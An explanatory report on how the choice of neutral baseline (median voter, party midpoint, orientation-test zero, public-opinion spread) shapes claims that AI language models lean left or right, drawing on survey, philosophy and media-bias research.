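# Choosing the neutral baseline when measuring political bias in AI

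## What is a political bias score measured from?

Political bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic tendency for a system's answers to favour one side of politics over another. Research on it mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a sequence. Developers turn this predictor, called the base model, into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output.

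Many studies have reported that AI assistants lean left. An answer can only be left of some other point, and anyone who publishes a bias score has chosen that point, knowingly or not. In this report, that point is the baseline, the position or pattern of behaviour that a measurement counts as neutral. A model's lean is the direction and distance of its answers from a stated baseline.

Measuring any kind of bias requires a baseline. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. In his examples, discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Bias*, a biased coin departs from the behaviour of a fair one, and a biased referee departs from impartiality between the teams. A rate of 60 percent heads shows bias only when compared with the fair coin's 50 percent. The reviewer thinks the definition is too broad, because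 a referee who misapplies a rule to both teams equally also departs systematically from the rulebook, yet most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. A model can likewise be wrong about politics in ways that favour no side. Even with a narrower definition, bias would still have to be measured from a standard, which makes political bias hard to measure because politics has no standard that all sides accept.

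### From answers to numbers

Researchers most often turn a model's prose into a numerical bias score with an orientation test, a fixed questionnaire that converts answers into a position on political axes. The best known is the Political Compass, a website with 62 propositions, each answered on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It gives one score for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian), each from -10 to +10.

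Early studies mostly made the model pick one of the four answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that models gave substantively different answers when they could write freely, and that just paraphrasing the proposition could change the result. Many later studies therefore let the model write freely and use a second program to label the text as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

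Political bias can also be measured without questionnaires. Rozado (2025) combined three orientation tests with three other methods in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. He compared the models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party. A model grader, a language model that scores the output of others, labelled policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The same grader rated the sentiment of texts about 290 public figures as -1, 0 or +1. All four methods put conversational models left of centre.

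Each method has its own zero. For the congressional phrases, it is the point where a text resembles both parties' speech equally. Rozado raises the possibility that phrases Democrats favour, such as "gun violence" or "unemployment benefits", are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" or "marine corps". If so, ordinary non-political prose would score as left-leaning. He calls this speculative. To check the method, he ran it on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and its scores correlated strongly (0.80) with published ratings of the outlets' bias. This is good evidence that the method puts outlets in roughly the right order, but not that its zero is in the right place, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

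### The model's position minus the baseline

The arithmetic behind a bias score is a subtraction:

bias = model's position − baseline

In an invented example, a model's answers place it at -2 on a scale from -10 (left) to +10 (right). Four possible baselines lie at different points on the same scale.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Baseline's position | Bias of a model at -2 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
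| National median | 0 | -2 | leans left |
| Party midpoint | +1 | -3 | leans further left |
| Expert consensus | -3 | +1 | leans right |
| International median | -4 | +2 | leans further right |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, but both the size and direction of its bias depend on the baseline. A headline that reports "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" without naming a baseline omits what the lean was measured from.

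Some claims don't depend on the baseline. Subtracting the same number from two models' positions leaves the gap between them unchanged, so "model A is three points to the left of model B" needs no neutral point. Neither does the claim that a model has moved right since its last version. But "model A is more biased than model B" does need one. Suppose one model is at -2 and another at -5, on a scale where the national median is 0 and the international median is -4. Measured from the national median, their biases are -2 and -5, so the second model is more biased. Measured from the international median, they are +2 and -1, so the first is more biased. A ranking of the "least biased" models therefore depends on the baseline, even when the models' order from left to right does not.

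The example also assumes that voters, parties, experts and foreign publics can all be placed on one line. The subtraction is meaningful only if every group has answered the same questions, or if there is a defensible way to translate between different questions.

### The zero inside an orientation test

Users of a political orientation test seldom choose a baseline, because the test comes with one. Its designers determined where the centre lies by choosing which propositions to include, how strongly to word them and how many points each answer earns.

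Suppose a test contains the proposition "Taxes on high incomes should rise slightly", and most people in some country agree. The typical citizen scores left on this item. If the test instead used "The state should confiscate all income above a fixed ceiling", most of the same citizens would disagree and score right. The public would move from the left to the right of the chart's fixed zero without anyone changing their mind.

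The Political Compass does not publish its scoring, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it from the coordinates the website returned for 372 randomly completed questionnaires. Eighteen propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and the remaining one affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points on an economic item and 0.47 on a social one, so both axes span about 20 points. A respondent lands at the centre when the positive and negative points cancel out. Debevc and colleagues note that there is no reason to think the centre matches the average opinion of any present-day public, and the propositions date from 2001.

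The Political Compass website advertises the test's "universality", describes its profiles as applicable to all democracies, and rejects the suggestion that it should "blow with prevailing political winds". A centre that stays fixed while electorates move is useful for comparing 2001 with 2026, but it is a poor stand-in for the middle of current opinion.

In *Why We Made the Political Coordinates Test* (2016), CelebrityTypes accuses a well-known competing test, which it does not name, of using a "left-libertarian baseline" that makes almost every contemporary party look right-wing and authoritarian. It says its own test follows the actual centre of Western democracies. CelebrityTypes is promoting its own product, so its account calls for some caution, but is first-hand evidence that test authors choose the zero point and do not all choose the same one. Rozado rescaled the results of both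 tests and a third to a common range and averaged them. Averaging may reduce the effect of any single questionnaire's quirks, but it also produces a centre that none of the tests' authors chose.

A score near zero is also ambiguous, because someone who ticks boxes at random on the Political Compass will land, on average, in the exact centre. Debevc and colleagues ran the test on eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and with 300 variations of the prompt. The larger models came out left and libertarian, while the smallest, with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored close to the centre. Exactly half of the smallest model's answers on economics pointed left and half right, as random answering would produce. For the largest Gemma model, 71 percent pointed left. The small model scored near the centre because it was hardly responding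 to the content of the propositions, not because its answers were moderate. Other strategies that ignore the content give scores away from the centre. For example, always choosing the first option, "strongly disagree", gives a social score of about +4.36, which is well into the authoritarian range.

### A more careful instrument, and its own zero

In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues tried to build a sounder measure. They took 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes in many countries, and, for comparison, from the Political Compass. Two members of the team labelled each statement as left or right, and as economic or cultural. The team then gave each statement to 11 models in 30 versions, combining three wordings, one of them reversed in political meaning, with ten ways of introducing the question. They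 ran each version three times, which produced 88,110 responses.

Their score starts from net agreement, the share of a model's answers that agree with one side's statements minus the share that disagree. Then:

bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The result runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 80 percent of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 10 percent, its net agreement with the left is 0.7. If it agrees with 30 percent of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 percent, its net agreement with the right is -0.3. Its bias is (-0.3 − 0.7) / 2, or -0.5.

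No model in the study was clearly on the right. Base models scored near zero, and in all three open families tested, the assistants built from them scored further left. GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre and GPT-3.5 well to the left, though even the most left-leaning models fell in the middle of their quadrant rather than at its edge. These models are several generations old, so the study is now more useful for comparing the instruments than for placing current models. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of some others, and the two instruments ranked the models similarly but not identically. Such differences can arise when items on the same topic score in opposite directions. On government assistance, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing,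 and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. The gap between questionnaires and concrete decisions is even wider. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that a left lean on a Swiss policy questionnaire gave way to a centrist position on real referendums.

The zero in Faulborn and colleagues' measure is easier to inspect than the Political Compass's, since anyone can read the formula and see that zero means equal net agreement with both sides' statements. Treating that as neutral is still a choice. The measure uses the survey's questions but not people's answers to them, so it cannot be used to work out where an ordinary citizen of any country would score. The two labellers agreed well but not perfectly on which statements were left and which were right. A model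 can also score zero by taking no stance, agreeing with everything, or answering at random, which is one reason to be careful with the base models' scores. Those models often gave unusable answers, and changing only the wording of the introduction moved one model's score from moderately left to strongly right.

### Position, conduct and effect

So far "neutral" has described a model's position, but people who demand neutrality from a chatbot often want neutral conduct or a neutral effect instead. Suppose users ask a model about raising the minimum wage. Its position would be neutral if it recommended a small rise, halfway between the proposals on offer. Its conduct would be neutral if it wrote equally good arguments for and against, depending on who asked. Its effect would be neutral if its answers left neither camp with more supporters than before.

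A model can treat both sides of a debate alike and still help one of them. If it refuses every question about the minimum wage while one side is already winning, its refusals help that side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make this argument about inaction in general in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They also deny that the middle of the spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political views too and have their own opponents. That seems right, and it limits what any score on a left-right scale can establish. A score of zero means the model is close to people at the middle of the scale, which gives everyone else a reason to call it partial.

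Political philosophers had already worked through much of this question as it applies to the state. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten distinguishes the intentions behind a policy, how the policy treats rival ways of life, and its effects on them. For example, legislators might establish the majority's religion purely to strengthen the state's authority. They may have no opinion on whether the religion is true, so in one sense their intentions are neutral, but the policy plainly favours one church. Similarly, a developer's good intentions would not show that a model is neutral. Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which means helping or hindering each side equally. The closest equivalent in AI research is a test that sends a model paired requests from opposite political camps.

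Effects are the hardest of the three to use as a standard. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises John Rawls as holding that neutrality of effect is impossible because institutions inevitably skew the social climate. A chatbot's effects are also hard to measure in practice, since they depend on who asks, how often and what they believed beforehand, none of which appears in the model's answers. Measuring effects also still requires a baseline. Patten defines a policy with neutral effects as one that is not expected to affect rivals unequally "relative to an appropriate baseline", and somebody must decide what that baseline is. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for approximations of neutrality, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. But judging how close a model is to neutral still requires some view of what neutral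 would be.

### Factual questions and value questions

The possible baselines also depend on whether a question is about facts or values. Whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduced employment is a factual question, which evidence can settle, at least in principle. Whether better pay for many workers is worth the loss of some jobs is a value question, and people who agree on every employment figure can still answer it differently.

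For a factual question, an obvious candidate for the baseline is the correct answer. Kelly counts accuracy among the norms from which a biased thinker departs. His reviewer prefers the standard of fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, because people who once believed that the sun circled the earth were following misleading evidence and were not biased. Neither standard depends on how many people, or which party, accept the answer. Value questions have no such standard, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else, such as the spread of public opinion or equal treatment of the people who hold each view.

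Orientation tests tend to mix factual claims with value judgments. One item in the Political Coordinates Test is that, overall, the minimum wage does more harm than good. This combines a claim about employment and prices with a judgment about how much each group's losses matter, but the answer moves the respondent along a single axis. When a reader objected that economists no longer dispute the merits of free trade, CelebrityTypes replied that the test follows what voters think, not what economists think, and added that economists tend to score well to the right of the general population. A model that answered the trade questions as most economists do could therefore score as right-leaning on such a test, whether or not the economists are correct.

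## Can the median voter be the neutral point?

CelebrityTypes built its test around what voters think. Many people who complain that a chatbot is biased have a similar standard in mind, and would call a model neutral on a value question if its position matched the public's. The usual way to reduce the public's views to a single point is to take the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side when voters are lined up from left to right. This baseline is based on people's own policy views, not on whether they find a model's text slanted.

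The argument for using the median voter is democratic. Every citizen counts once, and nobody, least of all a developer, has to decide whose values are correct. A small group also can't easily move the median. If the most extreme tenth of voters become more extreme, the average shifts but the median stays the same.

### The median voter theorem

Political scientists have a further reason to single out the median, known as the median voter theorem. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that the median voter's favourite option beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote if the options lie along one dimension and voters' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

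Suppose five voters want minimum wages of $8, $10, $12, $15 and $20. The median, $12, beats $15 because the three voters who want $12 or less prefer it, and it beats $10 because the three who want $12 or more prefer it. In general, $12 beats any other wage because the median voter and everyone on the opposite side of the median from that wage make up a majority. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs applied this logic to elections. Two parties that care only about winning will both move towards the median, since a party that stays away from it leaves its opponent the larger share of the voters.

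Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote. For example, three voters might be choosing between staying out of a war, limited intervention and full force. The first prefers less force to more. The second ranks limited intervention first, full force second and staying out last. The third wants to fight to win or not at all, so ranks full force first, staying out second and limited intervention last. Staying out then beats limited intervention, limited intervention beats full force, and full force beats staying out, each by two votes to one.

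The same can happen with two dimensions, even if everyone prefers the nearest position. Suppose three voters are placed on a chart with an economic and a social axis: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 4). The median is 0 on both axes, but (0, 0) would lose a majority vote to (2, 2), which is closer to both B and C. (2, 2) would lose to (2, 0), which is closer to A and B, and (2, 0) would lose to (0, 0), which is closer to A and C, so each of the three positions loses to another.

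Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when politics has several dimensions, a point that no alternative can defeat in a majority vote generally exists only if the other voters form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it, which is very unlikely in a real electorate. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when no such point exists, some series of majority votes can lead from any position to practically any other. A researcher can still calculate the median on each axis of a political chart, but a majority of voters may prefer some other point.

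### When every majority is on the left

A further problem arises even when each issue has only two answers, left (L) and right (R). Consider three voters and three issues.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | L | L | R | L |
| Issue 2 | L | R | L | L |
| Issue 3 | R | L | L | L |
| Left answers | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Every voter gives two left answers, so the median voter does too. A model that gives the majority answer on every issue gives three, which puts it to the left of every voter. To reach the median score, it would have to give the minority answer on one issue. If it switched to R on issue 3, it would agree with voter 1 on all three issues but with voters 2 and 3 on only one each. Its total agreements with the voters would fall from six to five, out of a possible nine.

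When a test has more than one question, "matching the median voter" can mean either having the median overall score or giving the majority's answer to each question. A model can do one without doing the other.

Ahler and Broockman, in *The Delegate Paradox*, found the same pattern among real voters. They examined the views of the five survey respondents at the ideological middle of Adam Schiff's congressional district in California on five bills from 2009. All five held a mix of liberal and conservative views, but on each bill most of them took the liberal side. Schiff voted for all five bills, so he looked more extreme than any of them, yet he agreed with them 72 percent of the time. A hypothetical moderate who opposed one of the bills would have been closer to their overall scores but agreed with them less often. The effect persisted across 40 issues and about 240,000 survey responses,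 where hypothetical members of Congress who always followed their district's majority were still more polarised than the people they represented. Real members, especially Republicans, were even more polarised.

Voters can also look moderate when few of their opinions are. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked people about 12 issues on seven-point scales. Point 3 was the typical Democratic position, 4 a moderate policy and 5 the typical Republican position. The ends of the scale were policies too extreme for most politicians of either party. Most people's average was close to 4, but on a typical question about 30 percent chose one of the two most left-wing policies. Somebody who wants a very left-wing health policy and a very right-wing immigration policy averages out as a centrist. People with moderate overall scores were no more likely than others to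 support moderate policies. Other political scientists estimate that many people who give mixed answers do hold views in the middle, so it remains in dispute how many voters only appear moderate. If models are measured against the average voter's score, the baseline may be a package of policies that hardly anyone wants.

### Comparing a model with the whole spread of opinion

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing models with the public one question at a time. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. The questions came from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew's data also showed how 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, had answered.

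The team recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option, rather than a single answer, and compared this spread with the public's. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one spread into the other. Moving 10 percent of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two options adds 0.2. The measure therefore takes account of the order of the options. If the whole public answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", whereas some other common measures would treat both as equally far from the public.

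A model's representativeness is then the average, over all questions, of:

1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A score of 1 means the model reproduces the public's answers exactly. In an invented example with four options, 40 percent of the public strongly favour a policy, 30 percent somewhat favour it, 20 percent somewhat oppose it and 10 percent strongly oppose it.

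| Model's behaviour | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly favour" (the most common answer) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "somewhat favour" (the median answer) | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| The same 40/30/20/10 spread as the public | 0 | 1 |

A model that can give only one answer scores highest by choosing the median, but it still falls well short of a perfect score because 70 percent of the public gave a different answer.

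Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all since superseded. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Base models were closest to moderate, lower-income people, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people. All the models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, Mormons and the widowed.

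The most heavily trained model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a higher rate than even Democrats gave him. It was less representative than the base model, davinci, of both conservatives (0.68 against 0.77) and liberals (0.72 against 0.77). A shift to the left can't by itself explain why the model became less like liberals. Much of the fall must come from the reduced spread of its answers, which a representativeness score doesn't separate from political lean.

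It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reproduce the spread of public opinion. If the public favored a policy two to one, a chatbot that matched this split would support the policy in two conversations out of three, and the advice each user received would depend on chance. Always giving the median answer would at least be consistent, but every user would hear the same side. A chatbot that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) quotes Santurkar as saying that models "should be more closely aligned" with public opinion, but she and her colleagues also warn developers against treating OpinionQA as a target.

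A chatbot could instead describe the split and take no side. That requires an accurate picture of public opinion, which models may not have. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on 84 policy questions. When they asked it to answer repeatedly as a member of a group, such as conservative white women, its answers varied far too little. When they asked it to estimate the group's percentages directly, it came closer to the real figures in 77 percent of cases and got the amount of variation about right. Direct estimates can still be lopsided. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating at 60 to 80 percent or more while polls showed the public almost evenly divided. A researcher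 who wants public opinion as a baseline therefore needs surveys of people.

### Current models and American voters

More recent models also differ from the public. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, since updated with newer models, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 41 models with 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of Americans. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer 46 policy questions in one word, such as "support" or "oppose". They then placed models and people on one scale using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which answers vary most. That line accounted for 32 percent of the variation, so most of the differences between people's answers lie outside the single dimension that the median voter theorem requires.

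Every model was on the Democratic side. The team also compared models with voters on each topic, using a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter was at about 0.30. Roughly half of the models' positions were below 0, to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 percent were above 1. The gap was widest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models were between 0 and 1.

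Most of the models' answers stayed the same when Aldahoul and colleagues dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, with agreement of about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is evidence against the possibility that the role-play results merely reflect a mistaken idea of what voters think.

The three-voter effect might also explain part of the gap, since a model that followed every majority would look more one-sided than the people it was following. The models were more one-sided. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as -1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The median respondent's variance was about 0.79, which corresponds to giving 73 percent of answers on one side. The models averaged 0.60, or 82 percent on one side, much like strong partisans. But the effect probably doesn't explain the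 whole gap, because Aldahoul and colleagues say that only a minority of American voters hold the positions to the left of strong Democrats. Since each of their topic scores combines several questions, counting how often each model gives the majority's answer to individual questions would be a more direct test.

### Which question, which public and when?

Capital punishment shows how much depends on the choice of survey. American majorities have supported it for decades, while many models have opposed it. Santurkar and colleagues mention that Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind described in 2022, said the death penalty shouldn't exist. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models neutrally worded questions about 107 controversies and made them choose a side. The five older models that answered the full set opposed the death penalty 82 percent of the time on average. Aldahoul and colleagues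 put real users' questions to five newer models. Most of these models' answers on abolishing the death penalty were liberal, whereas the original ChatGPT answers had typically been neutral.

How far models are from the public depends on the poll. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reported that 66 percent supported the death penalty for murder and 32 percent opposed it. Angelus News reported in *Poll* that Gallup found 49 percent in favour and 45 percent against in October, the first time since 1971 that support had fallen below half. The wording of the question matters too. The historian Daniel LaChance told KJZZ, in *Amid talk of public execution, public opinion on death penalty is split* (2026), that 60 percent of Americans prefer life without parole when polls offer it as an alternative.

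| Poll | Public opposed, or preferring life without parole | Models' 82 percent minus the public's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | 32% | 50 points |
| Gallup, October 2026 | 45% | 37 points |
| Life without parole offered, cited by KJZZ | 60% | 22 points |

The median respondent somewhat favours the death penalty in Pew's poll and prefers life imprisonment in the poll LaChance cites. In Gallup's poll, neither side has a majority, so the median person is among the 6 percent who took no side, if those people belong in the middle. The last row of the table is only a rough comparison, since models might also answer differently if offered life without parole. Asking models and people identical questions would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show which question measures the centre of opinion.

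Besides their wording, the polls differ in method and timing. Pew surveyed its panel online and notes that support for the death penalty runs higher online than by telephone. Gallup telephoned 1,200 people, as the Greek news site iefimerida reported in *ΗΠΑ* ("USA"), and began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee. Over a longer period, support in Gallup's polls rose from 42 percent in 1966 to 80 percent in 1994. A model that consistently opposed the death penalty would have been much closer to the median voter in 1966 than in 1994.

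The polls also cover adults, not voters. The two are easy to confuse. Gong and colleagues describe the 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study as adults, while Aldahoul and colleagues call them voters. Older and better-educated Americans vote at higher rates. On the death penalty, the age difference would make voters more supportive than adults as a whole, and the education difference would make them less supportive. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 63 percent of adults under 30 think the death penalty is morally justified for crimes like murder, compared with 70 percent of those 65 and over. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 57 percent think so, compared with 71 percent of those who did not go beyond high school.

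Researchers can reweight a survey to match the people who voted, or use questions from real ballots, as Barmettler did with Swiss referendums. Voters are the natural baseline for comparing a model with an election result, but all adults may be a better one for a chatbot that also serves people who can't or don't vote. In either case, the median would differ from country to country.

### Wrong majorities and informed opinion

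A more basic objection is that majorities can be wrong, as they once were about the sun circling the earth. Defenders of the median voter can reply that the baseline is meant for value questions, but people's values and factual beliefs are hard to separate in practice. In Pew's survey, 50 percent of those who favour the death penalty think it deters serious crime, compared with 17 percent of those who oppose it. Overall, 59 percent of Americans think the death penalty does not deter serious crime, but a majority opinion cannot settle whether it does. If some people's support depends on deterrence, better evidence could also move the median on the value question.

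This has led some political scientists to estimate what the public would think if it knew more. In 1996, Larry Bartels did so for presidential elections, and Scott Althaus later extended the approach to opinions on policy. They used surveys that measure both political knowledge and opinions. With a statistical model, the researcher estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, income, education and other characteristics. The researcher then predicts what each person would think if they had the highest knowledge score but were otherwise the same, and adds up the predictions. Suppose that among women with a given background, 50 percent of the least informed and 60 percent of the best informed support a policy. The researcher would then put support among all women with that background at 60 percent.

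Informed opinion is not always further to the left than actual opinion. Bartels estimated that Democratic candidates did almost two percentage points better, and incumbents about five points better, than they would have done with a fully informed electorate. Althaus estimated that an informed public would be more liberal than the real one on several social questions but more conservative on the size of government.

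It is also not the same as the opinion of educated people. Pew's figures for postgraduates don't adjust for age, income and other differences between education groups, and years of schooling are only a rough guide to political knowledge. Even if every American answered as postgraduates do, a majority would still call the death penalty morally justified.

Supporters of informed-preference estimates can argue that they respect voters' own values, since they change only what voters know. Their weak point is the assumption that less informed voters would come to think like better informed people who match them on the characteristics the survey records. People who follow politics closely may have had different values to begin with, or may have picked up their party's positions along with the facts, and a single survey can't rule out either. Someone also has to choose the knowledge questions, and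 the median voter was appealing as a baseline because it didn't require that kind of judgment.

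## Can the midpoint between parties be the neutral point?

The party midpoint is the point halfway between the main parties' positions, or the average position of a legislature. Parties state their positions openly, so a researcher who measures from them doesn't have to estimate what a better-informed public would think. The midpoint is appealing because it is roughly fair. A model halfway between two parties is equally close to both, so neither has more reason to complain.

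Researchers get party positions from four main sources. Votes in a legislature are the most direct. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) compares models' votes with those of the parties on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. Party manifestos are a second source, and they also cover subjects that never reach a vote. The Manifesto Project, an academic archive, sorts manifesto sentences by topic and subtracts the left-wing percentage from the right-wing percentage, so a manifesto with 30 percent right-wing sentences and 20 percent left-wing ones scores +10. Voting advice questionnaires, which match voters with parties before an election, show how each party answers statements that a researcher can also put to a model. The fourth source is what legislators say in debates. *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization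 Using Text-as-Data* (Engström, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using speech because votes, surveys of politicians and expert judgments cover limited periods and subjects.

### Scoring newspapers like members of Congress

Researchers used a party baseline to measure bias in news media long before they measured it in chatbots. Groseclose and Milyo's *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005) placed 20 American news outlets on the same scale as members of Congress. The scale came from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group that rates legislators from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for its positions. After adjustments to make different years and chambers comparable, the average Democrat scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1.

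Newspapers don't vote, but like politicians, they cite think tanks and campaign groups. Groseclose and Milyo searched speeches in Congress and the outlets' news stories for citations of 200 such groups. They left out editorials and citations that criticised a group or gave it an ideological label.

Suppose legislators with a score of 50 cite think tank A as often as think tank B, those at 75 cite A twice as often as B, and those at 100 cite it four times as often. A newspaper that cites A twice as often as B then scores 75. With many think tanks, the probability that a legislator or outlet with score x cites think tank j is:

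exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖx)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the think tanks, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number bⱼ reflects how much more often people cite the think tank as their score rises. The number aⱼ covers everything else that attracts citations, such as a reputation for good research. A computer then searches for the values of a, b and each outlet's score that make the observed citations most likely.

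Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored left of centre, and only Fox News' *Special Report* (39.7) and the *Washington Times* (35.4) scored right of it. The news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* were furthest left at 85.1. The *New York Times* scored 73.7, close to the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman at 74.2.

The method assumes that, ideology aside, reporters and politicians choose whom to cite in the same way. In *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, Nyhan (2012) gave several reasons to doubt this. Reporters may care more than politicians about technical expertise. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal groups, reporters will cite those groups more often without favouring their politics. Conservative groups may also put more effort into persuading Congress than into courting the press. In addition, the outlets' citations came from different periods, with the *Wall Street Journal*'s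 covering four months of 2002.

Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the point about expertise and controlled for signs of scholarly quality, such as staff with the title "fellow". The average outlet's score moved by less than three points. Nyhan replied that these signs put the Family Research Council, a conservative campaign group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation, so they may not measure expertise at all. This seems a serious weakness, since nothing else in the data separates reporters' politics from their preferences among experts.

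### Where is the centre of Congress?

Even if every score were right, the citations could show only where outlets stood relative to legislators. Groseclose and Milyo therefore chose the centre separately, and called this choice "a little more arbitrary" than the scoring. To estimate the position of the typical American voter, they averaged House and Senate scores from 1995 to 1999 and got 50.1. The average weighted senators by state population and included imaginary, very liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting representation in Congress.

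Groseclose and Milyo preferred the average to the median because hardly anyone in Congress was near the middle. In 1999, only three of the 100 senators scored between 33 and 67. With a gap that wide, the median can jump from one side to the other when a few seats change hands. Between 1995 and 1999, the House median averaged 40.6 and the Senate median 58.2, even after the adjustments. They also tried a centre of 54.0, from the more liberal Congresses of 1975 to 1994. Measuring the published outlet scores from each of these points gives very different rankings.

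| Centre | Position | Most centrist outlet | Rank of Fox's *Special Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| House median, 1995–99 | 40.6 | *Special Report* | 1st of 20 |
| Average of Congress, 1995–99 | 50.1 | PBS *NewsHour* | 5th |
| Average of Congress, 1975–94 | 54.0 | PBS *NewsHour* | 15th |
| Senate median, 1995–99 | 58.2 | ABC *Good Morning America* | 18th |

Most outlets are left of centre in every row, so that finding doesn't depend on which of these centres one picks, but the choice does affect which outlet is most centrist. In an early draft that compared outlets with the median House member, Groseclose and Milyo (2003) found *Special Report* the most centrist on one measure and the *Drudge Report*, a conservative news site, on another.

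### Rozado's party vocabulary

Nyhan thought politicians' language was a better starting point than their citations. He recommended the work of Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who in 2010 scored newspapers by their use of phrases typical of one party in Congress. Gentzkow and Shapiro claimed to measure only differences in slant, not bias relative to "unbiased" reporting. Rozado adapted their method for the first of his four measures of AI models, but he treats the result as political bias.

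He began with speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022. For each two-word phrase he calculated a chi-squared statistic, which is high when one party uses the phrase much more than the other. After removing phrases that were rare in the *New York Times*, he used the top 1,000 for each party as its vocabulary.

Each of 20 conversational models then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 texts about each of 290 public figures, which makes 5,160 texts per model. Rozado also tested six base models and two that had deliberately partisan training, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. To compare a model's use of the phrases with each party's, he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of frequencies that is zero when they are identical. The score is:

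distance from Democrats − distance from Republicans

For example, a model with a distance of 0.30 from the Democrats and 0.36 from the Republicans (invented figures) would score -0.06, on the Democratic side. A model equally distant from both would score zero, so the baseline is the midpoint between the parties' vocabularies.

All 20 conversational models scored on the Democratic side of zero, and so did the base models, but by less. The two partisan models help check the zero. LeftwingGPT scored well to the Democratic side, as expected, but RightwingGPT scored only slightly to the Republican side. LeftwingGPT may be the more partisan of the two, or the zero may be too far to the right because, as Rozado speculates, typical Republican phrases are rarer in ordinary English.

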